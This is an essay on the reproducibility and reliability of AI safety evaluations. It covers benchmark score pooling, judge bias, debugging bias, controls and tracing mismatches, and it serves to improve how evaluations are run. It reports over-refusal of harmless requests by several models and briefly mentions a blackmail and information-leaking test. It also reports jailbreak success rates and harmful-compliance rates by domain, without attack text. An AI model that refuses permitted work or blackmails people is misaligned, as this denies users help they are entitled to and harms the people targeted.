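These results include a real case of the pooled-correlation error. The correlation between the two formats is 0.95 across the ten combinations of model and benchmark for BBQ and sycophancy, but 0.71 within sycophancy and only 0.31 within BBQ.

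### How reliable is a combined safety score?

Gringras also divided up the variation in all 60,112 results. The choice of benchmark accounted for 15.1%, the model for 1.5% and the model-by-benchmark combination for 1.9%. Most of the rest was variation between individual answers. The 15.1%, which Gringras emphasises, mainly reflects differences in difficulty, as does the shared factor in the cybersecurity audit. The comparison between 1.9% and 1.5% is more informative, because it shows that how a model did relative to the others depended at least as much on the benchmark as on any general tendency to be safe.

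A reliability coefficient, G, estimates how much of the variation between the models' combined safety scores would carry over to other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Gringras reports a G of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

Gringras had reported a more dramatic result in a February 2026 blog post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. The October version of the paper revises several of its figures:

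| Result | February post | October paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability of a combined score | 0.000 (0.000 to 0.752) | 0.251 (0.000 to 0.879) |
| Variation due to the benchmark | 19.3% | 15.1% |
| Effect of the answer format on BBQ | +16.2 points | +4.8 points |

The post concluded that no combined score from these benchmarks had any reliability and that safety rankings "reverse completely" from one benchmark to another. The paper says only that rankings depend on the benchmark and that the data can't show whether the reliability is close to zero or high. The paper's reading is right, because only five models have complete results and the interval is therefore wide.

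The zero now appears only in the data from before the exclusions. Those data included 2,000 sycophancy records that were labelled Gemini 3 Pro but came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. With direct questions, these records gave "Gemini" the lowest sycophancy score, 6.0%, although Gemini 3 Pro had the second-highest average on the other three benchmarks. The mislabelling created a large but false model-by-benchmark effect, which probably helped produce the zero. When a model's ranks on two tasks are very different, a team should confirm that the same model answered both.

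### Five models in seven domains

Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, found even larger differences between tasks but a fairly stable order of models. Bugaud wrote 20 scenarios in each of seven domains and asked five open models for help with the harmful act, three times per scenario. These are the shares of responses with substantive harmful guidance:

| Domain | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 3 | Gemma 3 | DeepSeek R1 | Mistral Nemo |
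| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human trafficking | 5% | 7% | 8% | 27% | 27% |
| Corruption | 7% | 15% | 10% | 38% | 38% |
| Environmental crime | 0% | 27% | 32% | 37% | 28% |
| Election manipulation | 3% | 22% | 17% | 35% | 48% |
| Labour exploitation | 20% | 50% | 57% | 50% | 72% |
| Scientific fraud | 25% | 67% | 93% | 75% | 88% |
| Surveillance | 52% | 92% | 93% | 92% | 100% |

The mix of domains in a test could easily reverse a comparison between models. Mistral Nemo is the least safe model on average, but its compliance rate would be 31% on a test of trafficking, corruption and environmental crime, while Llama, the safest, would have a rate of 52% on a test of surveillance. Re-weighting by domain may not be enough to make results comparable. Within labour exploitation, average compliance was 0% for scenarios about exploiting migrants and 84.4% for those about monitoring workers,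 so two tests with the same share of labour items could still have very different rates.

The differences between models look somewhat more regular when expressed as odds ratios. Llama's and DeepSeek's compliance rates are 22 points apart on trafficking and 50 on scientific fraud, but the odds ratios are about 7 and 9. The ratio still varies between tasks. It is 4 for labour exploitation and about 16 for election manipulation, where Llama complied only twice in 60 attempts.

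Bugaud calculated a rank correlation for each of the 21 pairs of domains. All were positive, with an average of 0.68. If the correlations were independent and each equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability that all 21 would be positive is less than one in two million. Bugaud gives this probability as evidence for a stable hierarchy of models.

The 21 pairs are not independent, because they come from only seven rankings. If the models rank similarly on trafficking and corruption, and on corruption and elections, they will probably rank similarly on trafficking and elections too. A test based on Kendall's W, which compares the seven rankings directly, puts the probability of agreement this strong arising by chance at roughly one in 2,000. That is a thousand times higher than Bugaud's figure, but it is still good evidence that the order isn't random.

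Much of the agreement comes from Llama, which had the lowest rate in every domain. Without it, the average correlation falls to about 0.35, and four of the 21 pairs of domains become negatively correlated. The other four models still rank somewhat similarly across domains. Under the same test, agreement at least this strong would occur by chance about one time in 40. Bugaud's results therefore support the claim that Llama is the safest of these five models much better than they support the full ranking.

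The seven rankings also share a judge, Gemma 3, which was one of the models tested. If it misjudged one model's style of answer, it could have done so in every domain and made the order look more stable than it is. A second judge, Llama 3.3, agreed with Gemma 3 on 94.9% of a sample of 140 answers, but it was also one of the models tested, and no person checked the ratings.

Bugaud repeated the study on five closed models through GitHub's Copilot product and describes the pattern across domains as identical in shape. This is hard to assess because many of the rates are at or near zero. All five models scored 0% on corruption, elections and trafficking, so the results for these domains can't be used to rank the models or the domains themselves. Claude Opus 4.7, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had average rates of 0.2%, 0.7% and 1.2%, or about one, three and five harmful answers out of some 420 per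 model. Scientific fraud and surveillance again had the highest rates, but in the opposite order.

### Why the two studies differ

Both papers recommend reporting safety results by task instead of as one score. But their data differ on whether a model that is safe on one task tends to be safe on the others. A simple version of Gringras's coefficient, applied to Bugaud's table, gives a reliability of 0.94 for the average of the seven domains, or 0.82 without Llama. With Llama included but only four domains, to match Gringras's four benchmarks, it would be about 0.9.

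The most likely reason for the difference is that Bugaud's domains all measure one behaviour, refusing harmful requests, while Gringras's benchmarks measure four, including answering safe requests. GPT-5.2 came second of five on sycophancy, but it refused 57.1% of the safe requests in XSTest and OR-Bench, against an average of 30.9%. There is no strong reason to expect refusing harmful requests, avoiding sycophancy and answering harmless questions to be correlated.

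Gringras's figures fit this explanation. For the five models with complete results, the rank correlations under direct questioning are 0.9 between sycophancy and TruthfulQA, 0.7 between sycophancy and BBQ, and 0.6 between TruthfulQA and BBQ. (The BBQ and TruthfulQA rates come from subsets of 300 items.) The ranking on XSTest and OR-Bench, derived from the published totals, is almost unrelated to the rankings on sycophancy and TruthfulQA. So even in this study, three of the four benchmarks give roughly the same order of models under direct questioning.

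Gringras's coefficient is also a stricter measure because it counts changes caused by scaffolds as unreliability, whereas Bugaud tested every open model in a single set-up. BBQ adds little to a ranking because all the models scored close to its ceiling, with only 6.6 points between the best and the worst. Each analysis includes five models, so adding or removing one can change the result a lot, as Llama's removal shows.

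### Four grades of agreement

For a test with several tasks, "consistent with earlier results" can mean at least four things, each stricter than the one before. This table uses models X and Y again, whose odds ratio was about 1.6 on both tasks. Each row after the first shows a possible result from a new test.

| What agrees with the earlier study (invented rates) | Task 1: X, Y | Task 2: X, Y | Enough for |
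| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier study | 10%, 15% | 60%, 70% | |
| Order within each task | 20%, 45% | 30%, 32% | Choosing the safer model for a task |
| Also the odds ratios between models | 40%, 51% | 33%, 44% | Saying how much safer one model is |
| Also the pattern across tasks | 18%, 26% | 75%, 82% | Finding the tasks that need the most protection |
| Also the rates | 10%, 15% | 60%, 70% | Applying a limit or predicting the number of harmful answers |

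In the second grade, the new test may change the odds by a different factor on each task, as long as the factor is the same for every model. In this example, Y's odds are still 1.6 times X's, but task 1 now looks more dangerous than task 2. In the third grade, the factor must also be the same on every task, and in the example all the odds double. Only the last grade requires the same rates, within a margin the team fixed in advance.

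*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compares judge models with human raters and also reports consistency separately from absolute agreement.

A company choosing a model for one purpose needs only the lowest grade of consistency, on tasks that resemble its own use. If it chooses by an average over several tasks, the order within each task is enough only when one model is safer on all of them. Otherwise the choice depends on how large the gaps between models are and how the tasks are weighted, so the rates also have to be close to the earlier ones. Adding new models to an old table of results also requires the highest grade.

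A team that plans to test a safety instruction often doesn't need equal rates, because it will measure the effect within its own pipeline. It does need tasks with room for improvement. For Llama, surveillance would be a suitable domain, but environmental crime would not.

With many tasks, at least one pair of models will probably swap ranks by chance, so the team should treat near-ties as ties here too. If the grades differ between groups of tasks, it should report each group's grade. The blackmail port reaches the second grade on blackmail, as far as ten runs can show, because the same change in the odds fits all four models. It fails the third grade when the information-leaking test is included, because Claude Opus 4's rate fell slightly on blackmail but rose sharply on leaking, and no single change in strictness can explain both.

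## Can a faulty evaluation match earlier results, and a sound one fail to?

Both seem to have happened with a benchmark for reading brain scans. In *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote new code for five published benchmarks, including this one, and experts checked it. One agent's code gave 8.5% on a measure of locating anomalies in the scans, close to the published 8.8%, but the experts found that it used the wrong formula. They judged the code's classification score correct, but it came to 89.1%, against a published 5.3%.

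The new runs used a newer model, which could explain some of the differences. The close match might also mean that the original researchers used the same "wrong" formula. Either way, no one could have known from the scores alone which code the experts would approve.

### How much a match should change a team's mind

A match with earlier results is evidence that a pipeline is sound, but the evidence is weaker if faulty pipelines often match too. Suppose, in an invented example, that a team thinks its new pipeline is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and that a sound pipeline would match 90% of the time and a faulty one 30% of the time. Out of 100 sound and 100 faulty pipelines, 90 sound ones and 30 faulty ones would match, so 90 of the 120 matching pipelines would be sound. A match therefore raises the team's confidence that its pipeline is sound from 50% to 75%.

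| Standard (invented) | Sound pipeline matches | Faulty pipeline matches | Chance it is sound after a match | Chance it is sound after a mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Loose | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |

Under the loose standard, a match gives the team almost no information. More of the sound pipelines would probably also match under a looser standard, but even if all of them did, the 53% would rise only to 56%.

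The team can use the sample sizes to estimate how often a sound pipeline would match the earlier result. How often a faulty one would match depends on the fault. A pipeline that loses every answer won't match a published rate of 61%, but one with a slightly lenient judge easily could. To get a rough idea, the team can break its own pipeline on purpose, for example by cutting answers short, removing the system prompt or using a much weaker judge. If most of the broken versions still match the earlier result, a match is only weak evidence that the pipeline is sound.

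### Errors that two studies share

Comparing two studies can reveal faults only in the parts of the pipeline that differ between them. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers but also flags 20% of harmless ones, and 5% of a model's answers are actually harmful (these numbers are again invented). By the formula for judge errors, two studies that use this judge would both report a rate of about 23.5%. A third team with an accurate judge would find about 5%, see that two published studies contradict its result, and might conclude that its own test was broken.

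Sharing a judge with the earlier study can therefore raise a faulty pipeline's chance of matching from perhaps 30% to 80%. A match is then as weak as evidence that the pipeline is sound as it is under the loose standard.

Nguyen and colleagues took their model judge from StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark for jailbreaks. The instructions they print tell the judge to "Err on the side of giving higher scores" when it is unsure how convincing or specific an answer is, so studies that reuse these instructions share a bias toward higher scores. The bias may be small. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues found that their judge scored answers only 0.012 higher than people did, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the bias could be larger with another underlying model, and comparing two studies that both use the instructions wouldn't reveal it.

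Running the same instructions on a different model removes only part of the shared error, because the judging method also causes errors. When Mu ran six judging methods on one underlying model, their agreement with human labels differed substantially.

Datasets and code can also carry errors from study to study. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, are for bomb-making instructions. A model that is unusually strict on that subject will look a little safer in every study that uses AdvBench. Two teams that use the same harness also share its bugs.

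A port has to share the original's items and judge, so a match can't show whether they were any good.

### Debugging until the results match

*A precision measurement of the muon decay parameter delta*, a 2011 particle physics work, warns that researchers may look harder for software bugs when a result disagrees with their expectation than when it agrees. This bias applies equally to AI evaluations.

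Suppose an earlier study found a rate of 30% and a new pipeline gives 47%, because a judge error adds 12 points and a missing system prompt adds 5 (invented numbers). The team fixes the judge and the rate falls to 35%. If they count a difference of up to 5 points as a match, they stop looking for faults while the system prompt is still missing. If the two faults had cancelled out, the first result would have matched and the team would not have looked for either one.

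Every revision also gives a faulty pipeline another chance to match. If each version had an independent 30% chance of matching, a faulty pipeline would match within five tries 83% of the time. A sound one would almost certainly match by then, so after a match the team could be only about 55% confident that its pipeline was sound, compared with 75% if it had allowed a single try.

Safety tests are especially prone to this. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) list twelve faults in their own measurements, six of which made models look safer than they were. They argue that a broken safety test will by default show that no attack succeeded, and that nobody looks for a bug after seeing that result.

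The best-known story about this bias concerns the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan measured it with falling oil drops, and his 1913 value was about 0.6% too low because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. In a 1974 speech, the physicist Richard Feynman said that later measurements were each a little higher than the last. In his account, physicists searched for errors when their number was far above Millikan's but "didn't look so hard" when it was close.

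The record supports only part of this. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024) lists three later values of 159.24 (1928), 159.88 (1929) and 160.31 (1931), all in 10⁻²¹ coulombs. Millikan's value was 159.2 and today's is 160.22. The later values do rise, but the whole correction was complete by 1931, three years after the first of them, and the last is slightly too high. They also don't show how hard anyone looked for errors.

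The evidence is better for one reviewer, Raymond Birge, who left Erik Bäcklin's high value out of a 1929 review of physical constants and averaged Millikan's result with another measurement that agreed with it. Birge reasonably thought that such a pioneering experiment probably contained undiscovered errors, but he also objected that including Bäcklin's value would make the average suspiciously high. Bäcklin had used X-rays, so the viscosity of air didn't affect his result. Anyone who repeated the oil-drop experiment with Millikan's figure for viscosity would have made the same error as Millikan.

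*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) discusses the history of four measured quantities. By a standard measure of misfit, new results were about twice as close to the published averages of their time as to today's accepted values. Either bias or shared methods could explain this.

Results can also agree with expectation despite plain mistakes. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes how Nichols and Hull, who measured the pressure of light, used a wrong constant, took some logarithms to the wrong base and made errors in units. Their results seemed to confirm the theory, and nobody found the mistakes until Bell and Green reanalysed the data.

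Teams do need to investigate unexplained mismatches, which is how the AI safety institutes found the fault in Singapore's answer parser. The bias comes from investigating only mismatches. To reduce it, a team can settle three things before it sees any rates:

- **The comparison:** which models, requests, settings, judge and statistic it will use.
- **The tolerance:** the largest gap it will accept as a match, and why.
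- **The stopping rule:** a fixed set of checks that it will complete whatever the result, such as reading 30 transcripts per model and labelling 100 answers by hand. It then reports the result, even if the rates still differ.

The team should change the code only for a reason other than matching the earlier result, such as cut-off answers in the logs. It should also report its first result and how many revisions followed, because a match on the first try is stronger evidence than one on the fifth.

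Physicists sometimes go further and hide the answer from themselves. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes how Dunnington measured the electron's charge-to-mass ratio. The result depended on an angle in the apparatus, and he didn't measure that angle accurately until he had finished the analysis. An evaluation team could ask a colleague to withhold the published rates until the code is final.

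*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* raises the objection that hiding results can severely hinder the search for systematic errors. This applies to AI evaluations too, where a 20-point gap from the published rate is often the first sign of a bug. A sensible compromise is to debug with the published rates visible for some models and hidden for the others until the end.

### Checks that need no earlier study

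Human labels test the judge directly. Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate 1,361 answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful, after rescaling) and compared the median ratings with the scores of nine automated judges. These are five of them:

| Judge | Average lean | Average error, all answers | Average error, answers people rated above 0 | Rank correlation with people's order of attacks |
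| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | 0.37 | −0.39 |
| PAIR (model judge) | +0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.76 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT (model judge) | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

Across all answers, the moderation filter's average error was slightly smaller than PAIR's. On the answers that people considered at least partly harmful, its average error was more than three times PAIR's. The filter did well overall mainly because it gave low scores and many of the answers were harmless.

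Few of the attacks worked on the first three models that Souly and colleagues chose, so they added Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, to get enough harmful answers. The judge they were testing was their own, but Mu's later comparison also found that it performed consistently well.

Harmless requests are another useful control, because they expose a judge or a model that treats everything alike. Zhang and colleagues gave their yes-or-no judge four models' answers to harmless requests, and it counted 61% to 70% of them as successful attacks. On harmful requests, the success rate it reported almost exactly matched the share of requests that the model hadn't refused. The judge was counting compliance as harm. Such a judge might look adequate in a test made up entirely of harmful requests, even though it would also count vague or useless answers as successes.

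They ran the same control on the models. Each model received 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics, first in plain text and then in a disguised spelling. These are the shares that the models refused:

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
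| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

All four models look safe and nearly equal on the disguised harmful requests. Their responses to the harmless requests show that Llama had stopped distinguishing these from the harmful ones, while Qwen could still largely tell them apart.

A faulty pipeline could easily match refusal rates this high. With a second disguise, Mistral refused every request, harmful or harmless, because it couldn't read any of them. A bug that garbled the text might produce the same 100%, and the model would look very safe to a team that sent only harmful requests. These results come from small open models, and Llama did better with the second disguise, refusing 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones. Adding harmless requests as a control takes little effort, though, and would suit almost any refusal test.

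Researchers can test whether an evaluation pipeline detects a behaviour by running it on models they have altered to show that behaviour. Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom this way, using system prompts to give Claude models ten unusual traits, one at a time. Bloom ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with its ordinary counterpart, and the models that conducted and judged the conversations couldn't see those system prompts. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten traits.

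The exception was self-promotion. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so the test had no difference to detect. Without the transcripts, this result would have looked like a failure of the test.

The result also depended on which model played the user. For one trait, the altered and ordinary versions were only about 1 point apart on the 10-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about 6 points with other models. A pipeline may therefore pass this control with one model in that role and fail it with another. A system prompt may also make a behaviour more obvious than training would, so a pipeline that passes may still miss subtler cases.

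### When the earlier result is at fault

If a pipeline passes these controls and still misses the published rate, the team should examine the earlier study more closely. Suppose one in five published rates is wrong, and a sound pipeline matches a wrong rate only 10% of the time. Under the ordinary standard in the first example, the chance that the new pipeline is sound despite a mismatch would then rise from 12.5% to 27%.

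Yong, Menghini and Bach reported in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) that a simple attack on GPT-4 succeeded on 43% of harmful requests. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result and at first thought they had succeeded. Bowen, Emmons and colleagues recall in *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (2024) that the first sentences of one answer looked much like the published excerpt, but the rest was so vague that it would have given an attacker little or no useful information. Souly and colleagues found that the answers were "generally vacuous or incoherent".

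The 43% may still have been an accurate count. Yong and colleagues had people label an answer as a success if the model engaged with the request and stayed on topic, with a separate label for unclear or nonsensical answers. An answer can meet that rule without being useful, but their summary also described the answers as providing actionable help. If Souly and colleagues had used the same rule, they might well have matched the rate and never noticed the problem.

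"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" scored 37 attacks with StrongREJECT, which gives a refusal 0 and otherwise averages ratings for how specific and convincing the answer is, each rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1. Most attacks did much worse than in the papers that introduced them, and many with reported success rates near 100% scored below 0.2. However, success rates and StrongREJECT scores are on different scales. If a model never refused but its answers always earned 2 out of 5 on both ratings, a study that counted non-refusals would report 100%, while StrongREJECT would give 0.25.

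The attacks also tended to make the models less capable, which helps to explain the low scores. GPT-4o normally answered 75% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, but its accuracy fell below 15% under one family of attacks.

Researchers may take a long time to suspect a published result. *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* (Schaeffer, 2026) describes a colleague of Schaeffer's who spent three months trying to improve on a prominent method for generating text, and discovered that unequal tuning could make almost any method look like the best one. The group examined the original paper closely only after that, and found its evidence weak. Later readers may not hear of such a problem even after someone finds it, because machine-learning conferences have no official process for correcting flawed papers (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025, *Position*).

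### Tracing the cause of a mismatch

The cheapest first step is to score each study's saved answers with the other study's judge. This needs no new answers from the models, so it works even if the hosts have withdrawn them. In this invented example, the old pipeline gave 20% and the new one 38%:

| | Old judge | New judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old answers | 20% | 31% |
| New answers | 26% | 38% |

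Changing the judge adds 11 or 12 points, and changing the answers adds 6 or 7. The judge accounts for most of the gap, so the team should label some of the answers the judges disagree on. To explain the rest, the team can put the old prompt, settings and requests into the new pipeline one at a time, and then together, since they can interact.

Zhang and colleagues sent disguised requests inside a message announcing the disguise. To separate the effects of the two, they also sent the message with requests in plain text. For Llama, the message alone raised refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%. For Qwen, it raised them only from 11% to 12%, and most of the effect came from the disguise itself.

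Swapping components shows where a gap arises, and reading transcripts often shows why. Benjelloun and colleagues' work on AbsenceBench is a good example. This benchmark asks models to find what someone has removed from a text, and it covers poems, number sequences and code changes. The agents built one pipeline with the original paper's prompts and another with a more generic prompt. Both ran Claude Sonnet 4, because the model behind the published scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was no longer available. The table gives F1 scores, which false alarms lower:

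| Part of the test | Published, older model | Generic prompt | Original prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 72.7 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Number sequences | 96.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Code changes | 40.0 | 23.4 | 44.7 |
| Average | 69.6 | 74.0 | 81.1 |

Under a 5-point limit on the average, the generic prompt would pass and the original prompts would fail. But the generic prompt's average is close only because gains of 26 points on poems and 4 on number sequences and a loss of 17 on code changes partly cancelled each other.

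The breakdown also shows that the two pipelines differ only on code changes. On those, the model listed 26.1 lines per answer with the generic prompt and 13.1 with the original, while the correct answers averaged 3.8. Both pipelines found more than 90% of the missing lines, but the generic one produced 20,071 false alarms, compared with 8,277 for the original. The prompt is the likely cause, because only the original tells the model to concentrate on the changed lines. Running the generic pipeline with the original prompt and no other changes would test this.

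The 26-point gap on poems is harder to explain. It appears with both prompts, so the newer model may be better at the task, but nobody can rerun the old model to check.

An earlier run of both pipelines had gone wrong on long inputs. Benjelloun and colleagues reran the test in smaller batches and checked that each batch had the right number of answers in the right order. Pooled over all items, the score rose from 71 to 96 with the original prompts and from 59 to 92 with the generic prompt. The checks didn't involve the published scores, so they couldn't bias the results towards those scores.

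On another benchmark, CoRe, copying a published setting made the match worse. The published score was 92.5. One agent used the paper's limit of 2,048 output tokens and scored 80.2, while another didn't know about the limit and scored 94.6. Of the first agent's 489 answers, 15 were invalid, while none of the second's were. Benjelloun and colleagues think the model's hidden reasoning had used up the tokens before it could answer. But only 3% of the answers were invalid, so it would be worth rerunning the test with just the limit changed to see whether that explains the whole gap between the two runs.

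SAGE-Eval, the only safety test among the five, had a simpler problem. The paper said that a model judged the answers, but the paper left out the examples in the judge's instructions, so the agents wrote instructions without any. The full instructions were in the original researchers' public code. With those instructions, the two new pipelines gave safety scores of 32.7% and 34.6%, compared with the published 30.8%.
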